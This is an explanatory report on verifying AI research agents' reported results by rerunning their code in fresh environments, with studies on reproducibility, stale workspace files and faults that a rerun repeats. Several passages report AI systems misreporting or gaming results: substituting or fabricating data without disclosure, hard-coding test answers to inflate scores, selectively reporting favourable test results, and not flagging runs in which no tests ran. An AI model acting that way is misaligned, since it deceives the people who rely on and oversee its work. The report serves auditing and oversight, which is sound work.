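A script may finish half of its experiments and then crash. *PAPERBENCHX* records the failure but still gives credit for whatever the regenerated files support. The grating task has five cases (a grating without slots and four slot widths), so a script that stops after the third can still earn credit for the first three. If the evaluator's software fails, the developers withhold judgement until they have repaired the software. Alexander is stricter and counts a submission as running only if every script ends without an error and the paper is produced.

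Partial credit makes sense in a benchmark, which measures how much an agent can do. Someone deciding whether to believe a report needs to know, for each number, whether the rerun reproduced it, produced a different value, or never got as far as computing it. An overall score of 60% would hide this.

The checker also has to decide whether to rerun a script that fails. The *PaperBench* paper describes a single run, but the software apparently allows retries. According to *PaperBench troubleshooting*, OpenAI's code includes a function that, if a script fails early, creates an environment with Python 3.11 and reruns the script there. A likely reason for using Python 3.11 is that Ubuntu 24.04 comes with Python 3.12, which some older libraries don't support. The UK version also has a retry threshold, which its example command sets to five minutes.

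A retry like this can prevent a sound experiment from failing because of a trivial mismatch. But it also means the checker changed the environment until the code worked, which wouldn't have been necessary if the submission had declared its Python version. The record should therefore include both attempts. ARI leaves retries off unless the user asks for them.

### When a full rerun takes days

The simplest way to avoid long reruns is to choose shorter experiments. OpenAI excluded papers that needed training on several machines at once, and *PAPERBENCHX* had experts pick claims that an agent could reproduce within the time limit. *PaperBench* also has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only the code.

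Someone checking an agent's own research has to work with the experiment the agent ran, and may not have the resources to rerun all of it. One option is to rerun a sample. If the agent reports an average over ten random seeds, the checker can run two of them in full and compare the results with the agent's records for those seeds. The checker should pick the seeds at random, and only after freezing the submission, so that the agent cannot prepare those two with special care. A match makes the other eight results more credible but doesn't confirm them.

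If even a single training run takes too long, the checker can run the beginning and compare it with the agent's log. Stopping the full script early is better than setting a smaller number of training steps, because many training programs adjust the size of their updates to the planned length of the run. A run planned for 1,000 steps can therefore differ from the first 1,000 steps of a longer one. Close agreement would be good evidence that the submitted code produced the log up to that point, but it would not test the final accuracy.

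The checker can also load the agent's trained model and repeat only the final evaluation, which takes minutes. This does not show whether the submitted training code produced the model or whether the training used the test images.

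## How often does agent-written code run outside the environment it was written in?

A rerun can't check a reported number if the code stops with an error first, and this happens often. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) tried to run 300 projects written by AI coding agents, using a clean machine. Every prompt had asked for code that would work there, but 95 of the projects failed.

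### Why code that worked for the agent fails elsewhere

Suppose an agent writes a script that trains a classifier on a spreadsheet. The script stops because tqdm, a library for progress bars, is missing. The agent installs tqdm but never adds it to the requirements file. The table shows this invented script's requirements file beside the packages the script loads.

| requirements.txt | What the program loads | On a fresh machine |
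|---|---|---|
| pandas==2.2.2 | pandas, NumPy, python-dateutil, pytz, six | Works, because the installer adds the other four automatically |
| scikit-learn | scikit-learn, SciPy, joblib, threadpoolctl | The installer picks the newest version, which may differ from the agent's |
| requests==2.32.3 | Nothing | The installer adds a package that the program never uses |
| (not listed) | tqdm | The program stops with an error |

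NumPy is a *transitive dependency* here, a package that one of the listed packages needs. Leaving such packages out of the file is usually harmless. The missing tqdm stops the program immediately, but its name appears in the error message. The unpinned scikit-learn could cause more trouble, because a newer version may run without an error and give a different accuracy.

Python's installer also can't supply *system libraries*, which belong to the operating system. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) gives the example of pyzbar, a Python package that needs the system library libzbar0. If the agent's machine already has libzbar0, a script that uses pyzbar will run there, and the agent has no reason to mention the library.

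Other failures come from the agent's files and settings. A script may read its data from an *absolute path* such as /home/agent/data.csv, which exists only on the agent's machine. It may rely on an environment variable that the agent set with a command hours earlier. It may also start from a cleaned dataset made by a script that the agent has since deleted.

Human researchers make the same mistakes. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists the reasons published research code failed when OpenAI's Codex agent tried to rerun it. One project was missing a data file called "Coding Stories 2.csv". Another used functions from the R library dplyr without loading it, presumably because the author had already loaded it in the same R session. A third tried to save its output in a folder that did not exist. Some projects needed Stata, a commercial statistics program that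 the machine did not have.

### How many projects ran unaided

Vangala and colleagues call their main measure *executable reliability*. It is the share of an agent's projects that run in a clean environment with only the dependencies and instructions that the agent supplied:

executable reliability = projects that run unaided / all projects the agent wrote

Researchers gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.1), OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts covered ordinary programming work, such as web scrapers, data analysis and machine learning, and called for 40 projects in Python, 35 in JavaScript and 25 in Java. The researchers reset the test machine to the same 91 packages after each project so that nothing left over from one could help the next. They counted a project as a failure if it needed even one extra package or a small correction.

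| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80% | 60% | 80% | 73% |
| Gemini | 100% | 71% | 28% | 72% |
| Codex | 88% | 54% | 24% | 60% |
| All three | 89% | 62% | 44% | 68% |

Under this strict rule, 14 of the 95 failures were projects that started but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully.

Missing packages caused only ten of the failures. Fifty came from bugs in the code, including uninitialised variables, malformed configuration files and wrong assumptions about where files were. Another 16 projects were too malformed to run. Four conflicted with the system, and the remaining 15 had other problems, such as two packages that needed different versions of a third. The researchers spent an average of 15 minutes debugging each failed project.

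Many of these bugs would have stopped the code on any machine, including the agent's. Vangala and colleagues describe the agents as generating code once, and recommend that future agents test it in clean environments. A research agent usually runs its script many times before reporting a number, so it will already have fixed most such bugs. The overall failure rate of 32% is therefore probably too high for research code. The figure for missing packages may be too low, though, because an agent that never runs its code won't install a package by hand and then forget about it.

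The study also sorts dependencies into three layers. *Claimed dependencies* are the packages the agent lists. *Working dependencies* also include any missing packages the researchers had to identify. *Runtime dependencies* are everything the program loads, including transitive dependencies. In one machine learning project, the agent listed three packages (scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib), the code also imported NumPy, and the running program loaded 52 packages.

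Vangala and colleagues treat this expansion as a serious problem and report that runtime dependencies outnumber claimed ones by 13.5 to one on average. The average is hard to rely on because the paper gives Python's ratio as 2.5 in a chart and 12.3 in an equation. A high ratio is also weak evidence of trouble, since the installer normally finds the extra packages itself. Even leaving NumPy off the list did no harm in this project, because the other three packages all depend on it. The main risk is that the installer selects versions of those extra packages at the time of the rerun, and these may differ from the versions the agent had.

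### What happened when agents could repair their code

Two of the same researchers, Vangala and Malik, published a larger study in 2026. They chose 50 self-contained tasks, such as encrypting a file or fitting a linear regression, and asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini to do each one in Python, JavaScript, Java and C++, for a total of 600 projects. Claude Code then did every task twice more in new conversations, which brought the total to 1,000. The prompts asked for exact versions of all dependencies, including transitive ones.

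Each project ran in a new container with Ubuntu Linux and the basic tools for its language. If it failed, a researcher copied the error message into the conversation with the agent, which could then revise its code and list of dependencies, for up to ten repair turns. The researchers did all of this by hand because they found the failures too varied for an automatic system.

The table shows how many projects in three of the languages ran before any repair, and the last column gives the final figure for C++.

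| Agent | Python | JavaScript | C++ | C++ after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86% | 96% | 36% | 100% |
| Codex | 88% | 88% | 44% | 94% |
| Gemini | 32% | 84% | 80% | 98% |

Only 18% of Claude Code's Java projects ran on the first attempt, but all of them ran after repairs. Across all four languages, the agents got all but six of the 600 projects to run, usually within three turns.

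C++ gives the clearest example of agents misjudging what is installed on the machine. Of Claude Code's 32 failed first attempts, 28 stopped because the code needed a system library that the container lacked, such as OpenSSL, which handles encryption. Codex had five such failures, and Gemini had none. Claude Code and Codex fixed all of these failures once they saw the error message, so they could evidently write code for the bare container but had assumed that more software was installed.

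### Comparing the listed packages with the loaded ones

Vangala and Malik also checked whether the agents' lists of dependencies were accurate. They used Sciunit, a tool that records every file a running program opens, and matched the file paths to packages. They could then compare three sets of packages: those *declared* in the agent's first list, those *installed* after the last repair, and those *loaded* during the traced run.

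The next table applies their measures to the invented script from earlier. The agent declared three packages, and the program loaded ten. Once someone adds tqdm, the installer puts 16 packages on the machine, because requests depends on four other packages and pandas depends on a time zone database that the script never opens.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented script | Average JavaScript project |
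|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom rate | Declared but not loaded / declared | 1/3 = 33% | About 49% |
| Hidden rate | Loaded but not declared / loaded | 8/10 = 80% | About 62% |
| Bloat rate | Installed but not loaded / installed | 6/16 = 38% | About 22% |
| Inflation ratio | Installed / declared | 16/3 = 5.3 | 11.4 |

The agents' package lists were much more accurate for Python. On average, the program loaded 94% of the packages the agent had declared, and the agent had declared 71% of the packages the program loaded. The average inflation ratio was about 2.1 in Python and 4.0 in Java.

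These measures are a weaker guide to whether code will run than one might expect. The lists were far less accurate for JavaScript than for Python or Java, but each agent got at least 84% of its JavaScript projects to run at the first attempt. Of the eight hidden packages in the invented script, only tqdm would stop it from running. The same seems to be true of the real projects, where the packages most often hidden in Python were python-dateutil, pytz and six, all of which the installer adds along with pandas. Hidden packages matter more to someone checking software for security flaws, because they may never examine them.

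The C++ figures understate the accuracy of the lists. The compiler builds many C++ libraries into the program, so the program opens no separate file for them and the trace misses them. One such library, nlohmann_json, was counted as a phantom package in 65 projects. In any language, a trace also covers only one run, so it misses packages that the program would load only with other inputs.

### How far the agents disagreed

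Different agents often chose different packages for the same task. Vangala and Malik measured the agreement between two agents by dividing the number of packages both declared by the number at least one declared. If one agent lists pandas and NumPy and another lists pandas and SciPy, the agreement is 1/3. Agreement between Codex and Gemini averaged 0.073 in JavaScript, and even in Python no pair of agents reached 0.5. The two lists had no packages in common in 36% of the Python comparisons and 63% of the JavaScript ones. Some of these cases may reflect only a small difference, because the score is also zero when one agent uses only the language's built-in library and the other lists a single package.

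Claude Code never produced the same list in all three attempts at the same task, in any language. Its average agreement between attempts ranged from 0.07 in JavaScript to 0.14 in Java.

Two correct programs can use different libraries, so a difference in their dependencies is not in itself an error. But a checker who receives code without a list of dependencies can't ask the agent to redo the task and use the new list, because that list would belong to a different program.

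Claude Code declared outside packages about 92% of the time even on tasks that the researchers judged possible with the built-in library alone. Each extra package can fail to install, and projects that declared more packages were less likely to run on the first attempt in Python, Java and C++. This is only a correlation, and harder tasks may need more packages.

### What changed between the two studies

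Some success rates were much lower in the second study than in the first. Gemini's fell from 100% to 32% in Python, and Claude Code's fell from 80% to 18% in Java. The agents are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year. The second study used different tasks and asked more explicitly for exact versions of transitive dependencies, which gives an agent more lines to get wrong. According to its abstract, newer agents show no meaningful improvement, but the conditions differed too much for a comparison of the two studies to establish that. The paper also gives only general model names, such as "Claude Opus", without versions.

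The second study is better designed in other respects. No task depends on an outside service, so a failure is easier to attribute to the agent's work. Sciunit traced programs in all four languages, while the first study used it only for Python. The agents also repaired their own code, whereas in 2025 the researchers debugged the failed projects.

Neither study asked agents to do research or compared any output with a reported result. The studies therefore give only a rough idea of how often a rerun will fail to start or finish, and the rate for research submissions could be quite different.

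### Should a checker repair the submission?

A missing package isn't evidence for or against the reported number. The agent may have done the experiment carefully and reported it accurately. But a rerun can't check the number until the code runs, and people disagree about whether the checker should get it running.

Some reviewers of human research make extensive repairs to the code. In one case in *AutoAppendix* (2025), a reviewer found that a project did not list a package it needed, and one script failed in the container because of conflicting dependencies. The reviewer combined results from the container with others from the host machine and concluded that the results were reproducible. Repairs can also be automated, as with the program Trisovic and colleagues used to clean up R files and install missing libraries. According to their results table, it raised the share of files that ran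 from 25% to 40%, a somewhat smaller gain than the abstract implies. They report that it broke no file that had previously run.

Volunteers in the CODECHECK scheme run the code behind research papers. *CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021) explains that the checker follows the author's instructions, reports any problem and waits for the author to fix it. The two repeat this until the code works or the checker concludes that it can't be made to work. A check usually takes two to five hours, not counting the computation. A later talk, also titled *CODECHECK* (Eglen and Nüst, 2026), describes the same cycle. *PaperBench* counts only regenerated results, although an agent can still earn partial credit for code that looks correct but did not run. In the Inspect Evals version, reproduce.sh must install its own dependencies.

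The argument for repairing code that fails to run is that rejecting it wastes good work. If the only problem is that tqdm, a progress bar library, is missing, anyone can install it in a minute, and it won't change a classifier's accuracy. A checker who stops at the error learns how the agent packaged its code but hasn't tested the experiment.

The argument against repairing a submission is that some of the choices involved can affect the result. If the submission does not specify a scikit-learn version, the checker has to pick one. The newest version available on the day of submission is a sensible guess, but if the accuracy then differs from the reported figure, the guess might be the cause. A missing dataset is worse, because a replacement may contain different rows.

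Requiring submitted code to run as delivered is also fairer to agents than to people, because agents can meet the requirement with little effort. A scientist who published code five years ago may have changed jobs and lost the original machine. An agent can test its script in an empty container before submitting it, and Vangala and Malik's results suggest that it will fix nearly all failures to run there if it sees the error messages.

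The checker should first run the submission untouched. If it fails, the checker should record the failure and then, in a separate attempt, make and log repairs that don't change the experiment, such as installing the named package, creating an empty output folder or correcting the path to a file that the agent supplied. If a repair requires editing the experiment itself, the checker has to examine the result as a new submission.

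Sending the error back to the agent, as CODECHECK does with human authors, saves the checker work, but the agent might remove the part of the experiment that fails or write the expected number into the script. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen and colleagues found that fabrication tended to follow a failed execution, and an agent fixing a crash is in much the same position. The checker should therefore compare the old and new files line by line and rerun the whole submission, even if the agent says it only added tqdm to the dependency list.

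## What does a rerun detect that reading the code does not?

Running code shows what it does from a particular starting state. That state is the environment just before the run, including any files and settings left over from earlier work. The same script can give different results from different starting states. Someone who only reads the script has to assume a starting state, and will usually assume a sensible one.

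A rerun in a fresh environment runs the submitted code from a starting state the checker knows. If the result changes by more than chance or hardware can explain, the reported result depended on something in the old workspace or on code the agent did not submit. The checker doesn't need to know in advance what to look for.

### A leftover checkpoint

Suppose an agent trains a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative ones. It reports an accuracy of 91.4% after 20 passes through the training data. The submitted script contains these lines:

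```
if os.path.exists("model.pt"):
    model.load_state_dict(torch.load("model.pt"))
else:
    train(model, passes=20)
print(evaluate(model, test_set))
```

The file model.pt is a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of what the model has learned. The script loads the checkpoint if there is one and trains the model otherwise. Code like this is common, and most reviewers would pass over it.

Early in its session, the agent trained the model for 60 passes, and the script saved it as model.pt. The agent later decided that 60 passes took too long, changed the setting to 20 and ran the script again. The script found model.pt, skipped the training and tested the old model, which scored 91.4%. The agent wrote in its paper that 20 passes give 91.4%.

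Nobody fabricated the 91.4% figure. The log contains it next to the right label, so record tracing would accept it. The paper and the code both specify 20 passes, so a reader comparing them would find that they agree. If the agent reran the script to check, it would get 91.4% every time.

On a fresh machine there is no model.pt, so the script trains the model for 20 passes and prints 87.9%. The checker repeats the run with two other random seeds and gets 87.6% and 88.2%, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the missing 3.5 points. If the paper compares the method with an older one that scores 89.0%, its main conclusion is wrong.

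The rerun reveals this only if the checker has made sure that the submission contains no model.pt.

### Other leftovers from the agent's workspace

*Outputs from an older version of the code* cause a similar problem. Agents often use one script to run an experiment and another to turn the results into a table. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in the experiment script but then runs only the table script, which reads the old results file. The submission contains correct code and a table of numbers from the faulty code. A reader won't find the bug in the code, because the agent has already removed it. A rerun produces a new results file, and the table changes.

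*Cached results* can be harder to notice than a checkpoint because the script may not mention them. Some libraries save the results of slow steps in a hidden folder and reuse them the next time. Suppose an agent's helper function saves cleaned text under the name of the dataset. If the agent later changes how it cleans the text, the name stays the same, so the program keeps loading the old version. A fresh machine has an empty cache, so the program has to clean the text with the current code.

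The agent may also have run the steps in a different order from the one in the submitted code. It can run its scripts one at a time, in any order, and write the entry point, reproduce.sh, at the end. Suppose it chose the most useful input variables before setting aside the test data. The test data then influenced the choice, which tends to inflate the accuracy. If reproduce.sh puts the two steps in the proper order, a reader sees a sound procedure, but rerunning it gives a lower accuracy than the agent reported.

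### Faults that appear while the code runs

Agents often write code that keeps running after an error. A script might try to load a dataset and, if that fails, generate random data of the same shape. This *fallback* is useful for testing the rest of the program, but it can remain in the final version. Someone reading the code can see the fallback but can't tell whether the program used it.

Agents sometimes replace the data they were supposed to use. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two automated research systems on data in which they had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the examples. A valid method should not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively, on such data. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those three runs and two others, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own,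 and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

If a script falls back to generated data when loading fails, comparing results from a rerun exposes the fallback only if the data load in one environment and not in the other. If loading fails in both, or if the script always generates its own data, the results may still agree. The checker therefore also needs to look at which files the program opened. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a substitution that could not be detected from the numbers alone, because the measured durations were still within the accepted range. Evidence from the execution was decisive in detecting it.

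Errors can also disappear without any fallback in the code. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave coding agents an outdated command for running a project's tests. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one of the agent's attempts ran no tests. The agents had shortened the output by passing it through a second program, so the shell reported that program's success, and Claude Code did not flag any of these attempts as errors. Someone who saw the command in a script would reasonably assume that the tests had run. A rerun would produce no test results, which a checker who looks at the output should notice.

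*Library versions* can change what a line of code does. In 2019, version 0.22 of the machine learning library scikit-learn raised the default number of trees in a random forest from 10 to 100. A script that doesn't set the number will run under both versions but train a different model under each. If the submission doesn't pin the version, a rerun may show that the result depends on it, but not which version the agent used.

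A rerun shows how long the code takes, which is hard to judge by reading it. Suppose a paper reports ten training runs of 100 passes each, all on one GPU during a 12-hour session. The checker starts the script on the same type of GPU and finds within a few minutes that one pass takes 90 seconds, so the ten runs would need 25 hours. Unless the agent ran several at once, it can't have done the work it describes. It may have used smaller settings for the real runs and restored the full ones before submitting.

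A rerun can also reveal numbers in a paper that the code never produces. The submission might include a function that tests the model on noisy images, but the entry point never calls it, or calls it only with an option that nobody sets. A reader who finds the function may assume that it produced the number in the paper. After a rerun, the checker can compare each reported number with the new output and see which ones are missing. If the agent typed the number into the script, the rerun will print it again, so reading the code is the better check.

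### What happens when reviewers get more than the paper

Several studies have measured what reviewers find with different kinds of access. They used AI reviewers and mostly artificial errors, so their percentages may not apply to real submissions.

Reviewers can find many errors in a paper's text by reading the paper alone. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the best system may have found the most errors only because it flagged the most passages.

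Problems in an experiment may not be visible in the paper. Luo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect four such problems, including training on test data and reporting only the best of many results. Half of the projects it was given had the problem in question. With the paper alone, the model was right 51.4% of the time, about as good as guessing. With the code and logs as well, its accuracy rose to 74.0%, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Current models would probably do better.

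That study did not run any code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared record tracing, reading and rerunning on the same material. Dong gave each of 74 correct scientific programs a run log, a results file and a short report, and made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the report, results file and log no longer all agreed. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value into all three.

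Tracing caught all 49 inconsistencies but none of the 25 consistent fabrications, which contradicted nothing. An AI model that read each package four times caught 23 of the 25. Its explanation was sound in 21 cases, usually because it had worked out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that a result should be 1 where the report said 1000. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages. Eight of these flags were correct, because Dong had introduced small errors while building the packages, and the other four were mistakes.

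Rerunning the programs caught 70 of the 74 faults. It missed the other four because Dong used NumPy's default comparison, which ignores very small absolute differences. For example, NumPy treats a reported value of 10⁻⁹ as equal to a true value of 10⁻¹², even though the reported value is 1,000 times too large. A tolerance relative to the size of the result would catch most such errors, though it needs an exception for results that should be exactly zero.

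The test suited rerunning because Dong had confirmed beforehand that every program reproduced its original value. It also suited reading the code, because the outputs were single numbers or lists of at most ten items, which a capable model can often work out without running the code. Nobody can work out a neural network's accuracy from its training script this way.

Real code is harder to run, which reduces the benefit. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing system that checks a paper's claims against the literature, the derivations and the code, and runs the code where it can. On 28 papers with code, the full system wrongly accepted 6.5% of the flawed or doubtful claims, compared with 8.0% without execution. With execution, it also confirmed slightly more of the sound claims (80.0% against 76.8%).

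These gains are small, but the system obtained valid evidence from a run for only eight of the 28 papers. For the others, data or model files were missing, the software would not install, the program crashed, or the run did not test the claim. The system also had only an hour for each paper, including running the code. The averages therefore reflect how often a rerun succeeds under these conditions more than how much a successful rerun reveals.

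One of the papers presents a program that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. The system ran the program twice on the same scene, with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district". Both runs produced images, but the descriptions that reached the rendering stage were identical, so the instruction had made no difference there. A simpler reviewer that read the paper and the available code documentation in a single pass had accepted the claim about written instructions. The system also repeated the paper's measurement of image quality, where lower is better, and got 392.46 and 390.18, while the paper reported 368.72. Yue and colleagues could not explain the gap.

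### Grading code by its appearance

In 2025, *PaperBench* gave an early measure of the gap between code that looks right and code that gives the right results. It uses three types of criteria: whether the agent wrote code that appears correct, whether that code ran during the rerun, and whether the results matched the paper. The table gives the average scores.

| Who attempted the papers | Code written | Code executed | Result matched |
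|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, free to stop early | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, made to use all its time | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best of three human attempts (three papers only) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

When OpenAI stopped its o1 model from finishing early, the model wrote more than twice as much code that the judge considered correct, but its score for executed code did not rise. Someone who only read the submissions would have seen a large improvement.

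Many agents ran out of time or gave up, and some of their code may have been fine but never called by the entry point, so the scores don't show that nearly all of the code was faulty. Even the human experts scored only 8.9% for matching results. The models are also long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

The Code-Dev variant, which skips the rerun, cut the cost of grading from about $66 to $10 per paper. But its scores correlated only weakly with those of the full test (0.48 for o1), even though the full score also includes credit for code that looks correct.

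Judging code was also harder than judging regenerated results, which leave less room for opinion. OpenAI compared its AI judge with human graders, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for random guesses. The judge scored 0.72 on whether code was correct, 0.82 on whether it had run, and 0.94 on whether the results matched.

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead assessed code without running it. Agents wrote code for 30 machine learning papers, and an AI judge compared it with 1,491 specific claims about how the methods work, scoring each claim from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.221, and the best combination of model and software reached 0.301. For about 41% of the claims that scored zero, the agent's code used recognisable names but did something other than what the claim described.

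Running the code might not have exposed this, because a program can finish without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm. One of the agent systems ran its code and fixed errors as it went, but this raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score only from 0.272 to 0.277. Hu and colleagues also argue that results don't reliably show whether code follows a paper, because they depend on random seeds, software, data processing and computing power. The argument is weaker for a rerun of an agent's own submission, where the checker has the same code and data and can match the software and hardware.

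### Rerunning a study before its revision

Ko Fujimura made a rerun part of the research process in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. In each of five studies, an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol wrote a first draft. A reviewer running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then reran the study on a copy of the files and wrote a review, and the agent had two hours to respond. The reviews took 20 to 73 minutes, while the agents had worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours.

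All five reruns reproduced the reported numbers, so none led to a corrected result. In one study, the regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the submitted one. The reviewer's most important criticisms were about what the results meant.

The most serious one came from a study of whether satellite data help to match wetlands that flood in similar ways. The agent had planned a control with shuffled satellite data and had written a rule in advance for how to qualify its claim if the control did as well as the real data. The control did about as well, but the agent reported the improvement in its abstract without the qualification. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established an improvement from the satellite data. Across the five studies, the agents accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 points in full and the other 11 in part. They rewrote their abstracts and added planned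 results they had left out.

The agents knew from the start that they had to supply a working entry point, which may have led them to find stale files and missing steps themselves. The reruns may therefore have been more useful than they seem. Fujimura ran no comparison without the requirement or the reviewer, so the effect of either is unknown. Nobody reran the revised versions, although the revisions had added results.

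### Could a careful reader find these faults?

A careful reader of the code could find some of the problems that a rerun detects. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One expert credited an AI reviewer with finding a computational bias in the code that nobody could have found from the manuscript. In the 3D city scenes case, before the reviewing system ran anything, it had already detected that the program chose its descriptions from a prepared list.

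Reading is unreliable even when the code is short. In another experiment, Dong gave an AI auditor small Python functions that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. After eight readings, the auditor had flagged 30% of the faulty functions and 16% of the correct ones. For many of the faults it missed, the instructions did not specify what the function should do, so even a perfect reader might have missed them. An ordinary rerun, without the hidden tests, would not have caught these faults either.

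For most of the faults in this section, the code contains only part of the evidence. The table separates what a reader can see in the code from what determines whether the fault affected the result.

| Fault | Visible in the submission | What the reader would also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover checkpoint | The line that loads it | Whether the file existed, and which settings produced it |
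| Outputs of older code | The script that reads the results file | Whether the agent reran the experiment after its last edit |
| Cached results | Sometimes a cache setting, often nothing | What the cache contained |
| Unrecorded order of steps | The order in the entry point | The order the agent actually used |
| Fallback data | The code for the fallback | Whether loading the real data failed |
| Changed library behaviour | A missing version number | Which version the agent had |
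| Impossible running time | The number and length of the runs | How fast the code runs on that hardware |
| Numbers never produced | Which code the entry point calls | Usually nothing more |

A patient reader can normally confirm or rule out only the last fault from the code. Logs can help with several others. In the film review example, a log of the final run would show a test result but no training, and an attentive reader might wonder why. But the agent would have to keep and submit the right log.

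A reader who treated every line that loads a checkpoint or handles an error as suspect would end up with a long list of things that might have gone wrong. Most research code contains many such lines, and nearly all are harmless. The reader would have to run the code to find out which ones had caused a problem.

Sometimes a rerun shows only that the old environment affected the result. When Ding and colleagues reran archived evaluations of a coding agent, seven results for one task in the web framework Django differed from the recorded verdicts. Each received the same new verdict in all six reruns, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A later change to the list of required tests did not explain it either, and the researchers could not isolate the cause.

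## What can a successful rerun still get wrong?

A rerun can confirm that the code produces the reported number, but not that the agent's claim about it is true. Suppose an agent reports that its new training method raises a film review classifier's accuracy from 86% to 92% on reviews that weren't in the training data. A checker reruns the code in a fresh environment and gets the same numbers. But the training data may include some of the test reviews, or the code may use a different method from the one the agent describes. The agent may also have tried 40 versions and reported only the best.

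Agents can fix a crash more easily than an error that produces no message, so silent errors may make up a growing share of faults. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026), a World Bank blog post, cites a benchmark of econometric tasks. When agents could run and revise their own code, their share of correct results rose from 79% to 97%. In every remaining failure, the code ran but returned wrong numbers, which a rerun would presumably have reproduced.

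### Faults that a rerun repeats

*Data leakage* occurs when a model learns from the test examples, or from information about them, before the test. Suppose the film review dataset contains some reviews twice, and the script divides it at random into training and test data. Some reviews will end up in both parts, and the model can label those from memory. With a fixed seed, a rerun gives the same inflated accuracy. In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues cite earlier work that documented leakage in 17 scientific fields, and note that releasing code and data doesn't expose it by itself. A checker can search for reviews that appear in both parts, or test the model on new ones.

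A program can also calculate the *wrong metric*, and the choice of metric can greatly change a result. *Rollout Cards* (2026) gives an example from MLE-Bench, which tests agents on data science competitions. The same archived submissions score 34.2% if any above-median result counts as a success, but 13.3% if only a gold medal does. On another benchmark, changing the grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two automated research systems in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* sometimes replaced the metric the user had asked for, though they showed no sign of choosing metrics to make their results look better. A checker can catch a wrong metric, usually in seconds, by recalculating the score from the model's saved predictions with a separate program that follows the definition in the paper.

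A *weak baseline* makes a new method look better than it is. The agent may have tuned its own method for hours and run the old one once with default settings. The rerun repeats this unfair comparison. The checker can look up what the old method scored in other papers, or tune the old method as much as the new one and run it again.

A rerun can also reproduce a high score that came from an easy test. Luo and colleagues asked The AI Scientist v2 to plan studies using four datasets from a list of 20. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of the agent's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the list left those scores out.

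The code may also use a *different method* from the one in the paper, as in the 90 submissions that Lee and colleagues' judge flagged for this. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 96 code repositories written by research agents with the agents' reports, and also tried to reproduce the results. They found at least one conflict between report and code in 28 repositories. The most common kinds were a method that differed substantially from its description (ten repositories) and leakage (seven). One agent's report credited a technique with reducing prediction error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique instead.

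Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 of the 96 repositories, but in eight of those 33, the report conflicted with the code. Someone who relied on the rerun alone would have accepted all eight. The exact proportion is uncertain because all the repositories came from one research system, and the researchers had to leave out 92 others, mostly because data or model files were unavailable.

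A script may hard-code a result that it should calculate. Shen and colleagues found only one repository that did this, but an agent can also hard-code the answers to individual test questions. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to write a program that recognises which verses of the Quran appear in an error-filled speech transcript. Each agent worked alone in three runs, measuring its score after every change. Lower scores were better, and a program that did nothing useful scored 2.0. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078.

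Codex owed much of this lead to memorisation. Its three programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed into the code, and one had a rule that mapped a particular garbled transcript to its verse. Claude Code's programs contained none. The scoring software made memorisation easy by printing the correct verses after each mistake. A rerun on the same recordings would reproduce Codex's high scores. Verse numbers in this dataset have six digits, so the researchers could find them with a simple search, but most constants are harder to spot.

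*Selective reporting* can mislead even when the code is correct. Suppose all 40 versions of the film review classifier are 90% accurate, and their measured accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On average, the best of the 40 will score about 92.2%, and rerunning it with its original seed will give the same score. A few new seeds will bring the score back towards 90% if the luck came from the seed, but if it came from which reviews happened to be in the test set, the checker needs new reviews.

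Luo and colleagues tested how the two research systems choose which experiment to report. They gave each system five candidates, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Both systems systematically favoured strong test scores, even when the other results were weak. The submission may contain only the selected experiment, so a checker needs the session logs to find out how many attempts it was chosen from.

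### Complete runs with wrong results

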